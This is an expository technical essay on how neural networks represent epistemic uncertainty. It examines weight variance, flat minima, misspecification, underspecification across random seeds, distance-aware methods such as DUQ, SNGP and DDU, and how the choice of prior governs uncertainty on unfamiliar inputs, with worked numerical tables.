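Rügamer objects that the standard measures of epistemic uncertainty, including mutual information, depend only on a network's outputs and so miss the uncertainty in its weights. He proposes adding the total variance of the weights to the variance of the prediction.

One objection to the added term is that users act on predictions. A doctor choosing a treatment gains nothing from learning that two hidden units could be swapped. The term is also the same for every input, so it raises the scores of familiar and unfamiliar photographs equally and can't help distinguish them. Finally, it depends on how the model is written. Replacing the product ab with a single weight equal to 2 removes all the variance without adding any information or changing any prediction.

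The variance of the weights matters to procedures that work on the weights directly. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, trains a network on a second task while penalising changes to the weights that seemed important for the first. Rügamer tried it on a network with 20 hidden units where five would be enough, and found that redundancy inflated the importance scores about sevenfold. Correcting the scores reduced the error on the second task by about 0.125. Researchers who sample a posterior also often check that several independent runs agree. If they compare weights, runs that have found the same function may appear to disagree. These are good reasons to keep track of redundant weights, but they don't make the variance of the weights a measure of uncertainty about an answer. Rügamer says that working with functions instead of weights largely avoids the problem.

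### Flat minima

Researchers studying why networks generalise have often treated poorly determined weights as a good sign. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 for preferring flat minima, which are large connected regions of weight space where the error is nearly constant. Predictions on the training data are stable in such a region because the loss barely constrains the weights, which is the reverse of claim 1.

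The original argument that flat minima generalize better was based on description length. If any value of a weight between 0.3 and 0.7 works equally well, one digit is enough to record it, whereas a weight in a sharp minimum might need to be 0.5137. A network that needs fewer digits is a simpler account of the data and should overfit less. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) gives a geometric argument for classifiers. In a flat minimum, the boundaries between classes lie far from the training points, so a small change to the weights moves a boundary without misclassifying any of those points.

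Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling the weights can make the same function look flat or sharp. For example, suppose the model abx, with weights a and b, is trained with squared error on the single point x = 1, y = 2. Every minimum has ab = 2 and so gives the same function, but the curvature in the steepest direction is 2(a² + b²), which varies with how the product is split between a and b.

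| Weights (a, b) | Prediction at x = 3 | Steepest curvature |
|---|---|---|
| (√2, √2) | 6 | 8 |
| (1, 2) | 6 | 10 |
| (4, 0.5) | 6 | 32.5 |
| (100, 0.02) | 6 | 20,000 |

All four rows must generalise equally well, since they are the same function. Dinh and colleagues prove that in ReLU networks any minimum with non-zero curvature has an equivalent minimum that is arbitrarily sharp. Measuring the volume of the flat region doesn't distinguish between minima, because rescaling gives every one an infinite volume. They accept that minima which generalise well tend to be flatter in practice, but dispute that flatness, as people had defined it, could explain this.

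Later researchers responded with flatness measures that rescaling does not change. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, treats all weight settings related by a symmetry as a single point, defines flatness on the resulting space and, under additional assumptions, derives bounds on the error on new data. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) shows why this matters for softmax classifiers, where adding the same vector to the weights of every class leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A flatness score that changes under this shift cannot certify that a network is robust or serve as a sound training target.

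Even sharpness measures that are unaffected by rescaling are an uncertain guide to how well a network performs. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained image classifiers with and without common regularisation techniques, including one designed to seek flat minima. The regularised networks often ended up in sharper minima by these measures, but generalised better and gave better-calibrated probabilities. Among the unregularised networks, however, flatter minima went with smaller gaps between training and test performance.

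Even with a better measure of flatness, settings that fit the training data equally well can disagree about unfamiliar inputs. Flatness describes the training loss, which for the house data is constant along the line of settings through (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). These settings are not related by a symmetry, so removing symmetries leaves the line in place, and the settings still disagree about a house without a bathroom.

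### Certain of the wrong line

Now suppose that the truth is y = x², without noise, and that someone fits a straight line to inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. With unlimited data, the least-squares fit is

y = x − 1/6

and the posterior for the slope and intercept shrinks to these values. At x = 3, the line predicts 2.83, but the truth is 9.

The line's root-mean-square error on the training data is 0.075. If we model these errors as noise of that size, uncertainty in the weights gives the prediction at x = 3 a standard deviation of only 0.0065 after 10,000 examples and 0.00065 after a million. Even with the assumed noise included, the true value at x = 3 is more than 80 standard deviations from the prediction. The model also makes a confident error within the training range, predicting −0.17 at x = 0, where the true value is 0.

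More data from the same range make the line's weights more certain but don't improve its predictions. Data from a different range change the line. With inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2, the fit is y = 2x − 2/3, which predicts 5.33 at x = 3. Two people, each with unlimited data from one of these ranges, would both be certain of their weights, but their weights would differ. Neither would have found the true slope, because a parabola's slope changes with x.

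A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the distribution that produced the data. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews what happens to the posterior in this case. It usually concentrates on the parameters whose distribution is closest to the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. The influence of a poor prior fades as data accumulate, but the effect of a poor model generally does not. Even for these closest parameters, Bayesian intervals can have the wrong width, because the posterior's width comes from the model's assumptions about the data.

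As one remedy, Jewson describes raising the likelihood to a power below 1, which widens the posterior. For the line, a power of one quarter would double the standard deviation at x = 3 from 0.0065 to 0.013, which is still far too small to account for an error of more than 6.

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, propose a more radical change. The usual posterior favours parameter settings that explain all the data on their own. They instead score the prediction averaged over settings, so different settings can account for different parts of the data. The resulting posterior shrinks to a single setting if the model is right, but stays spread out if the model is wrong in a way that averaging can improve on. Applied to the parabola, it could keep several slopes and express some of the misfit. But its information about the misfit comes only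 from the training data. No line that crosses the parabola twice between 0 and 1, or touches it there, predicts more than 5 at x = 3.

A neural network can follow the parabola closely between 0 and 1, so this particular misfit would disappear. Its prediction at x = 3 would then depend on the network's design, the prior and randomness in training. A flexible model can therefore avoid a confident error, but the data may not determine its predictions at new inputs. It may also still be misspecified, which Jewson says can't be ruled out even in some very complex models.

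### Networks that tie in testing

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Retraining with a new random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training) can then give a model that fails differently. The lines fitted to the parabola, by contrast, all fail at x = 3 in nearly the same way.

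D'Amour and colleagues give an example from genetics that closely resembles the houses with equal numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model that predicts pressure inside the eye can use any variant in such a group to represent the rest. They built 1,000 models that used different representatives. The models performed about equally well on people from the mainly British population that supplied the training data, but their performance varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The models' rankings on the two sets of people had a correlation of only 0.135.

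They also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. On the ImageNet test set, their accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images gave little indication of which networks would be more accurate on the pixelated ones. Similarly, ten networks for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera not represented in the training data than on the standard test set.

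This variation gives some support to ensembles, since networks that score equally in testing can disagree on new inputs. On average, two of the 50 classifiers disagreed on 24.5 per cent of ordinary images, and on 50.9 per cent of images of the same classes from ObjectNet, a collection that shows objects in unusual settings. The higher disagreement was a sign that the images had changed, but it understated how often the networks were wrong. Their average accuracy on ObjectNet was only 25.9 per cent. Since an average pair agreed on 49.1 per cent of the images, it must have agreed on a wrong answer for at least 23 per cent of them.

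Underspecification has persisted in newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model six times from identical starting weights, using a different seed each time. The models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out speech from LibriSpeech, the source of their training data, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a separate collection of recordings. The model that did best on LibriSpeech did worst on Common Voice. For a version with four times as many parameters, the differences across three seeds were 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice. Training on more, and more varied, data reduced the seed's effect on most measures of fairness between groups of speakers but did not eliminate it.

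Claim 1 therefore needs to be about the output at a particular input. A prediction is stable at that input if all the weight settings that remain plausible give nearly the same output, however much the weights vary. This is close to a definition, so the main task is to show that the training data and the prior together determine the output there. Even then, a stable prediction can be inaccurate, as the line fitted to the parabola shows.

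## The distance view: uncertainty should grow away from the training data

The line fitted to the parabola made a wrong prediction at x = 3, with no indication of the error. On the distance view, a model should be uncertain there, regardless of how certain its weights are, because every training input lay between 0 and 1.

The argument for this view is that training data contain no direct evidence about regions they don't cover, so any prediction there depends on assumptions carried over from elsewhere. The house-price model's prediction for a house with 50 bedrooms and 50 bathrooms had almost no uncertainty only because the model assumed that every extra room adds the same amount to the price. A training set of ordinary houses can't test that assumption for a house that large.

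Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, call low confidence far from the data a minimal requirement for any classifier. When confidence is low, a car could fall back on its other sensors, and a diagnostic system could refer the case to a doctor. An unnecessary referral usually does much less harm than a confident mistake. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, likewise wants models to avoid confident decisions when their training data were limited or incomplete.

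### A model that behaves this way

A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel does what the distance view asks. With unit prior variance and unit length scale, the kernel between two inputs at distance d is exp(−d²/2). After one noiseless observation, the variance at distance d from it is

1 − exp(−d²/2)² = 1 − exp(−d²)

The table shows what happens if the prior mean is 0 and the observed value is 3.

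| Distance from the observation | Prediction | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.65 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.98 |

By distance 2, the observation has almost no influence, and both columns are close to their values before any data arrived. The variances depend only on where the observation was made, so they would be the same if the observed value were 300.

With many observations, the variance is the prior variance minus a weighted sum of the kernel's values at the training points. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) compares this sum to a kernel density estimate, which shows where data are common by placing a small bump on every training point and adding the bumps up. The paper describes the variance as roughly a constant minus the density of the inputs. This comparison holds only if the prior variance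 is the same everywhere and the kernel falls with distance, and the kernels of common neural networks lack these properties.

Even for the squared-exponential kernel, the comparison is only approximate. Suppose someone measures the function n times at one input, with noise variance 1. The posterior variance there is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.0099 after 100 measurements and 0.0010 after 1,000. The count of nearby data grows tenfold between the two, but the variance falls by only 0.0089 because it is already close to zero.

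The kernel also assumes an extremely smooth function, so precise measurements in one small area determine its slope, curvature and higher derivatives there. If ten noiseless points are packed closely enough around zero, the variance at distance 2 falls from 0.98 to about 0.01, although none of them is nearer to that input. Noise largely prevents this in practice, but uncertainty still depends on both distance and an assumption about how fast the function can change. D'Angelo and Henning therefore expect an exact match with the density only if data are unlimited and the length scale shrinks to zero.

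### Why ordinary classifiers become surer

A ReLU classifier tends to become more confident as inputs move away from the training data. It divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function, plus a constant, in each. A straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, every class score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing, and softmax turns that growing gap into near-certainty. If the gap between two class scores is 0.5 times the distance from the origin, the confidence is 0.73 at distance 2, 0.993 at 10 and 0.99995 at 20.

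Hein and colleagues prove that this happens in almost every direction, as long as no two classes' scores change identically in the last region. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the scores by a constant, only moves the problem further from the training data.

To measure how far out this high confidence begins, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until the network was 99.9 per cent confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Real pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to photographs. But when they clipped the multiplied images back to the permitted range, the ordinary networks were still more than 95 per cent confident on at least 98.7 per cent of them.

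Radial basis function (RBF) networks, an older design, avoid this problem. They compute each class's score as a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points, so every score approaches zero far from the data and the classes become equally likely. Hein and colleagues give a distance beyond which the probabilities must be nearly equal. For example, suppose there are ten classes, each bump has the form exp(−d²), where d is the distance from its centre, and the weights of any two classes differ by at most 100 in total. Every class then has a probability between 0.09 and 0.11 at any input more than 2.64 from all the training points. Hein and colleagues knew of no comparable guarantee for deep networks and called finding one a very important open problem.

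Their remedy was to train on noise images as well, searching around each one for the most confident prediction and pushing that prediction towards equal probabilities. For CIFAR-10, this lowered the average confidence on noise from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes, without harming accuracy. The improvement did not carry over to unfamiliar objects, as average confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100 stayed at 0.764. The theorem still applied, although the median factor needed to reach 99.9 per cent confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

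### Averaging over the last layer

Confidence far from the data can also come down if the weights have a distribution instead of fixed values. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, put a Gaussian over the weights of a two-class network. If m is the mean score at an input and v is its variance, the averaged probability is approximately

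σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

where σ is the logistic function, the two-class version of softmax. Far out, m grows in proportion to distance, but so does the standard deviation √v. Their ratio settles at a constant, and so does the confidence. Each plausible network is still nearly certain of its answer, but the networks disagree about which answer it is, and the average roughly reflects the balance of votes.

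Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the limit is below 1, even with a Gaussian over only the last layer's weights. But the limit can be far above one half, because it depends on how uncertain the weights are, and more data make them less uncertain. For a single slope with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the confidence far from the data exceeds 99.999 per cent. The two claims in the original intuition therefore conflict here, as they did for the straight line.

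In two-class experiments, Kristiadi and colleagues tested the last-layer method on noise images multiplied by 100. For a pair of CIFAR-10 classes, average confidence on these images fell from 98.9 to 50.6 per cent, but confidence on familiar test images also fell, from 96.3 to 76.4 per cent. They had set the prior variance partly using ordinary noise images, so the method had been partly tuned to be uncertain on noise.

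The theorem covers only two classes, and results with ten classes were uneven. On CIFAR-10, the last-layer method lowered the confidence on extreme noise from 98.7 to 17.4 per cent. On handwritten digits, confidence stayed at 99.9 per cent, while a more computationally demanding version covering all the layers lowered it to 55.6 per cent. The benefit was slight for realistic unfamiliar images. A network trained on CIFAR-10 detected street-view house numbers with an AUROC of 0.964, up from 0.958.

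A later paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), traces the remaining confidence to the finite number of ReLU units. It adds a Gaussian process that represents infinitely many further units, which switch on one after another as the input moves away from the origin. Each unit adds a random slope, so the extra variance grows with the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then outgrows the mean, and the predicted class probabilities approach equality for any number of classes.

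The next table illustrates both repairs for a score whose mean and standard deviation are 0.5 and 0.25 times the distance. The extra variance in the last column is one third of the cube of the distance.

| Distance | One fixed network | Gaussian over the weights | With the added units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.51 |

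The proof assumes a linearised network, a Gaussian posterior and training data close to the origin, where the added variance is negligible. The extension leaves the network's mean scores unchanged. It guarantees low confidence in the limit, but the added variance depends on distance from the origin rather than distance from the training data. If the training set has a cluster on each side of the origin, the empty space between them receives almost no extra uncertainty. To make the added uncertainty depend more on the data, Kristiadi and colleagues also apply the added process to the network's internal representations.

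### Keeping distances inside the network

A photograph can only be a limited distance from the training data, so a network needs to recognise unfamiliar photographs at ordinary distances. Several methods measure distance between features, which are the numbers a network computes in its later layers. These methods need only one network and one pass through it.

The main obstacle for distance-based methods is feature collapse, in which a network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. Training encourages this because representing differences between inputs that don't help separate the classes doesn't improve classification. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, where the label depends only on the sign of x₁. The best classifier ignores x₂, so even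 if x₂ is usually between −2 and 2, a new example with x₂ = 1,000 has normal-looking features.

Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), replaces the softmax layer with one centre per class, which follows the average features of that class during training. The score for class c is

K_c = exp(−(mean squared difference from centre c) / 2s²)

where s is a length scale. With s = 0.1, a typical difference of 0.1 per feature gives a score of 0.61, and a difference of 0.2 gives 0.14. The network predicts the class with the highest score and counts as uncertain if even that score is low. Unlike softmax probabilities, the scores need not add up to one, so a selfie given to a food classifier can score low on every dish.

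To discourage feature collapse, van Amersfoort and colleagues add a gradient penalty to the loss:

λ(‖∇ₓ Σ K_c‖² − 1)²

DUQ's training penalises the network if the sum of its class scores responds too strongly or too weakly to small changes in the input. Penalising only strong responses would not help, because a constant function would incur no penalty. In a two-dimensional test, DUQ's uncertainty was low only near the training points, while an ensemble's was high only along the boundary between the classes.

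Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the penalty speculative. The function g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ shows why. Its gradient has length 1 everywhere, so a penalty of this form would be zero, yet the function ignores x₂. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces DUQ's penalty with a network that is bi-Lipschitz by design, meaning that it can neither stretch nor shrink the distance between any two inputs beyond fixed factors.

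Two other methods use spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weight matrix to limit how much the layer can stretch distances. They apply it to residual networks, whose blocks add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. If the correction stretches distances by at most a factor of c, two inputs that are d apart leave the block between (1 − c)d and (1 + c)d apart. With c = 0.5, one block can at most halve a distance, but ten blocks in a row can reduce it to about a thousandth. With c above 1, the lower limit disappears, and the block may map different inputs to the same features.

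The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) puts an approximate Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel on top of these features. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class after training and treats low density as high epistemic uncertainty.

### How the distance-aware networks performed

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) compared these methods with Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles and plain softmax entropy. The main test was whether uncertainty was higher for a network's wrong answers than for its right ones when images became blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted. The paper also tested pixel-by-pixel labelling of simulated street scenes as the sun set and rain increased.

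The first three numeric columns give the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones. The last column gives the AUROC for telling street-view house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Errors, corrupted CIFAR-10 | Errors, corrupted CIFAR-100 | Errors, simulated streets | Unfamiliar house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 | – |
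| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.843 | 0.885 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 | 0.937 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | – | 0.843 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 | 0.925 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 | 0.663 |

DUQ has no results for CIFAR-100 or the simulated street scenes because its training failed on both. Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only single-pass method that consistently beats softmax entropy, although the two perform equally well on the street scenes in their results. Of DUQ, SNGP and DDU, only SNGP derives its uncertainty from predicted class probabilities. DDU did worse than guessing on the street scenes. The density of an image's features indicates how unusual the image is, but a network may label an unusual image correctly.

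However, the comparison is a weaker test of preserving distances than it looks. Postels and colleagues chose settings by validation loss, which measures how good predictions are on familiar data. For CIFAR-10, this gave DUQ a gradient penalty of zero, which removes the part meant to prevent feature collapse, and gave SNGP and DDU a spectral limit of 7, far above the value of 1 at which the lower limit on distances disappears. Still, their separate experiment with rotated digits suggests that stronger settings would not have helped DUQ, since a heavier gradient penalty went with worse ranking of errors (a correlation of −0.83).

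Results for detecting unfamiliar images also vary considerably with the training data. When Postels and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 instead, DDU detected house numbers better than an ensemble, scoring 0.809 against 0.741. In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022), DDU also did better than an ensemble on house numbers, scoring 0.896 against 0.829. In the same paper, DUQ at first failed to train properly on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It worked after the researchers replaced its gradient penalty with spectral normalisation and tuned it carefully, but its results varied widely between runs.

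Recent work still uses these methods but has not settled the disagreement. Valdenegro-Toro credits DUQ and DDU with high-quality epistemic uncertainty for the compute of a single network. *probly* (2026) presents a software library for uncertainty methods that includes both, but notes that DUQ's score measures total uncertainty and has no separate epistemic part. An input halfway between two centres may be ambiguous or unfamiliar, and its distance to the nearest centre can be the same either way.

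### A third kind of uncertainty

In 2018, Malinin and Gales proposed a separate category, distributional uncertainty, for uncertainty caused by a mismatch between training and test inputs, alongside noise in the data and uncertainty about the weights. One reason to separate it is that some uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs can remain even with unlimited training data, as it did for the house without a bathroom. D'Angelo and Henning doubt that "epistemic" is the right word for this kind of uncertainty.

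In this approach, a network outputs a distribution over class probabilities, usually a Dirichlet, instead of one set of probabilities. With two classes, a Dirichlet with parameters (100, 100) is concentrated near fifty-fifty, which suits a fair coin. One with parameters (1, 1) treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, which suits an input that the training data provides no information about. Both have an average of 0.5 and a total entropy of 0.693 nats, but the mutual information between the answer and the unknown class probabilities is about 0.002 nats for the first and 0.193 for the second.

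A fixed network can express this difference, but it still has to learn when to do so. Malinin and Gales trained theirs on examples of unfamiliar inputs, which leaves open how it behaves on other kinds. PostNet, a method that Postels and colleagues included in their comparison, uses density instead. It sets the Dirichlet parameter for each class to

1 + (number of training examples in the class) × (density of the input's features in that class)

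Where the density is close to zero for every class, all the parameters approach 1 and the distribution becomes flat. The third category then amounts to measuring distance in feature space, and has the same difficulties as other distance-based methods. PostNet ranked errors on corrupted CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.784, almost the same as that of softmax entropy.

### Whose distance?

All these methods need a measure of distance, and the obvious one for images, the difference between pixel values, can be badly misleading. For example, if an image shows a white vertical line on a black background, one pixel wide and 20 pixels high, moving the line sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels, while deleting it changes only 20. The Euclidean distance from the original is √40 ≈ 6.3 for the moved line and √20 ≈ 4.5 for the blank image, so the blank image is closer.

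D'Angelo and Henning found the same problem with real images. They trained Gaussian processes with a squared-exponential kernel to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. Some of the clothing images were closer in pixel distance to the training digits than some test digits were. A short length scale made the model uncertain about those test digits, and a long one made it certain about the clothing. They suggest that a distance measure reflecting similarity between images might work better.

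Distance between features depends on what the network has learned to represent. It can stay small when an image shifts by one pixel, but feature collapse can also keep it small when the image contains a new kind of object. Users usually care about distance in meaning, which can differ from both pixel distance and feature distance. Nightfall changes nearly every pixel of a street scene without changing any of its labels. A small unfamiliar sign may matter a great deal even though it changes few pixels.

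Van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that the training data alone can't determine which changes to an input should raise uncertainty. In their two-input example, the labels are the same whether x₂ is a medical measurement or the temperature on a distant planet. A doctor would want to know about a measurement of 1,000, but the classifier would be right to ignore the planet's temperature. They propose building in invariance to changes known to be irrelevant, as convolutional networks do for shifts in position, and keeping the network sensitive to other changes.

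Contrastive learning applies a version of this answer. It trains a network to tell individual images apart while treating altered copies of the same image, such as crops, as equivalent. Postels and colleagues found that a method trained this way detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.992, above the ensemble's 0.937, but reached only 0.794 at ranking errors on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They note that the alterations have to suit the task. Mirroring a photograph of a car still gives an ordinary car, but mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side, a rare condition that a doctor would want the system to detect.

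## The prior view: Bayesian inference alone does not make a network uncertain about unfamiliar inputs

DUQ, SNGP and similar methods are designed to make uncertainty rise away from the training data, but Bayesian neural networks are not. D'Angelo and Henning reject the expectation, held by many researchers, that uncertainty will rise anyway because networks whose predictions match on the training data ought to differ elsewhere. Bayes' rule only reweights the functions that the prior already contains, so whether the plausible functions differ far from the data depends on which functions the prior made likely.

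The simplest case has only two candidate functions, g and h, where h(x) = g(x) + 1. Both are equally likely at first, and g generates the data with noise of variance 1. After 20 observations, the odds in favour of g are typically about 22,000 to one, and the variance of the prediction has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.00005. It falls by the same amount at every input, even thousands of units from the nearest observation, because the only uncertainty was whether g or h was correct. Someone who knew that the truth was g or h would be right to be this certain.

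A neural network can represent far more than two functions, but the variance of its predictions far from the data depends on how much probability the prior gives to functions that disagree there. People usually choose a prior on the weights for convenience, without checking which functions it favours.

### The prior that a network's design implies

Every setting of the weights gives a function, so a prior on the weights is also a prior on functions. The latter is hard to describe for a network of ordinary size, but it has an exact form for an infinitely wide one. The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum with one term per hidden unit. If the weights are independent and the variance of each outgoing weight is inversely proportional to the number of units, the variance of the sum stays fixed as the layer widens. By the central limit theorem, the network then becomes a Gaussian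 process with the kernel

k(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² · E[h(f(x)) · h(f(x′))]

Here f(x) is the random signal that reaches a hidden unit, h is the unit's activation function, and E is the average over the prior. The constants σ_b² and σ_w² set the variances of the biases (constants added to each unit's input) and of the weights. For a deeper network, the formula applies again at each layer. The kernel therefore depends on the activation function, the depth and the prior variances.

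For one layer of ReLU units without biases, scaled conveniently, the kernel is

k(x, x′) = (1/π) · |x| · |x′| · (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

where |x| is the length of x and θ is the angle between the two inputs as seen from the origin. The distance between x and x′ does not appear on its own. The prior variance is |x|², so it is 1 at one unit from the origin and 100 at ten units. The table compares this kernel with the squared-exponential one, whose prior variance is 1 everywhere, after a single noiseless observation at (1, 0).

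| Input | Distance from the observation | Variance, ReLU kernel | Variance, squared-exponential kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.63 |
| (0, 1) | 1.41 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| (−1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.98 |
| (10, 0) | 9 | 0 | 1.00 |

The ReLU model is certain at (10, 0), the farthest input in the table, because the output of a ReLU network without biases is proportional to distance along any ray from the origin. Biases remove the exact zeros, but the kernel still depends on lengths and angles. The comparison with a density estimate therefore fails for this kernel, and D'Angelo and Henning see no principled reason to expect its uncertainty to identify unfamiliar inputs.

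Other activation functions come much closer. If the hidden units apply a cosine, the kernel is

k(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2) · [exp(−σ_w²|x − x′|²/2d) + exp(−σ_w²|x + x′|²/2d − 2σ_b²)]

where d is the number of input features. The first exponential is a squared-exponential kernel, and the second fades quickly away from the origin. Radial basis function networks give a squared-exponential kernel multiplied by a factor that shrinks with distance from the origin. The shrinking happens because the centres of the bumps come from a Gaussian around the origin. Beyond the region where the centres lie, every plausible network outputs nearly the same constant, so uncertainty falls again. A wider distribution of centres pushes this region outwards.

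### Tests on finite networks

Real networks have finite width, so D'Angelo and Henning used HMC sampling to check whether they behave like infinite ones. With 20 training points in two clusters on a plane, the uncertainty maps looked much like those of the corresponding Gaussian processes. An earlier version of the work, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021), includes ReLU networks with 5 and 100 units and acknowledges that the results cover only low-dimensional problems. On another dataset, of two concentric rings, ReLU networks did not become suitably uncertain in the empty centre or in the gap between the rings, whereas the squared-exponential kernel and the radial basis function network did.

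The scale of the prior matters as well as the architecture. D'Angelo and Henning fitted the same network to one-dimensional data with two Gaussian priors, only one of which divided the variance of the weights by the width of the layer. Both fitted networks matched the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data differed greatly. In an output layer fed by 100 hidden units, leaving the variance undivided makes the output's prior variance a hundred times larger, and the data reduce that variance only where they constrain the function.

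Later experiments also showed that a good fit is a poor guide to uncertainty elsewhere. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) compared activation functions in networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. Accuracy hardly varied, but epistemic uncertainty differed between activation functions. It grew smoothly and moderately with distance from the data for sigmoid units, but was erratic and very large for Hardswish units. With nearly all the activation functions, it still separated familiar from unfamiliar regions. In *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), ReLU networks had little or no uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs, regardless of the size of the training set. A Gaussian process classifier was highly uncertain about these inputs, but became less so as the training set grew.

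Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained networks on the middle of a wavy curve and tested them on its two ends. HMC's predictions were very overconfident, and their intervals contained almost none of the true curve. For wide ReLU networks, a much cruder approximation with a separate variance for each weight did better. Sheinkman and Wade suspect that HMC may not have explored the whole posterior. If so, the overconfidence would come partly from the sampler as well as the prior, and the result would support D'Angelo and Henning less strongly than it appears to. The calculations for infinite width are more informative here because they involve no sampling.

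### Digits and clothes

D'Angelo and Henning's experiment with handwritten digits and clothing also tested kernels derived from neural networks. It used SplitMNIST, which divides the MNIST digits into five pairs, such as 0 and 1. Each Gaussian process was trained on 1,000 images of one pair to predict −1 for one digit and 1 for the other. With the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network, uncertainty was much higher for one ordinary test digit than for one clothing image from FashionMNIST. They also searched planes through image space for the points of lowest uncertainty, and the images they found barely looked like digits.

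However, that digit was the most uncertain of the familiar test images, and that item of clothing was the least uncertain of the unfamiliar ones. The averages over the five tasks are very different. The last two columns give the AUROC for detecting digits from the other pairs and for detecting clothing.

| Kernel | Test accuracy | Other digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential, length scale 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
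| Squared-exponential, length scale 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| ReLU network, infinitely wide | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Cosine network, σ_w² = 100 | 98.99% | 0.895 | 0.973 |

The ReLU kernel detected clothing almost perfectly, and better than the kernels whose behaviour D'Angelo and Henning can justify. They attribute the squared-exponential kernel's weaker results to its reliance on pixel distance. The table also shows that their argument is limited, since the ReLU kernel can work on a particular pair of datasets without a general reason to expect it to. However, its good score on clothing gives no assurance that it will detect other kinds of unfamiliar images.

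### A confident forecast from periodic data

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that good predictions and high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs can be conflicting aims. They generated 35 noisy observations of a sine wave between 0 and 12.5, which is almost two full cycles. They then fitted two Gaussian processes, one with a squared-exponential kernel and one with a periodic kernel, under which the function has the same value at inputs a whole number of cycles apart.

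On held-out data, the periodic kernel had a mean squared error of 0.014 and the squared-exponential kernel had 0.029. The reported spreads are wide (0.008 and 0.016), so the errors alone are weak evidence that the periodic kernel predicts better. The marginal likelihood, the probability each model gave to the training data before seeing it, also favoured the periodic kernel, by a factor of about 58 on average. But the periodic model is no less certain at an input a hundred cycles away than at the matching point inside the training range, so we can't use its uncertainty to tell that an input is far from the data.

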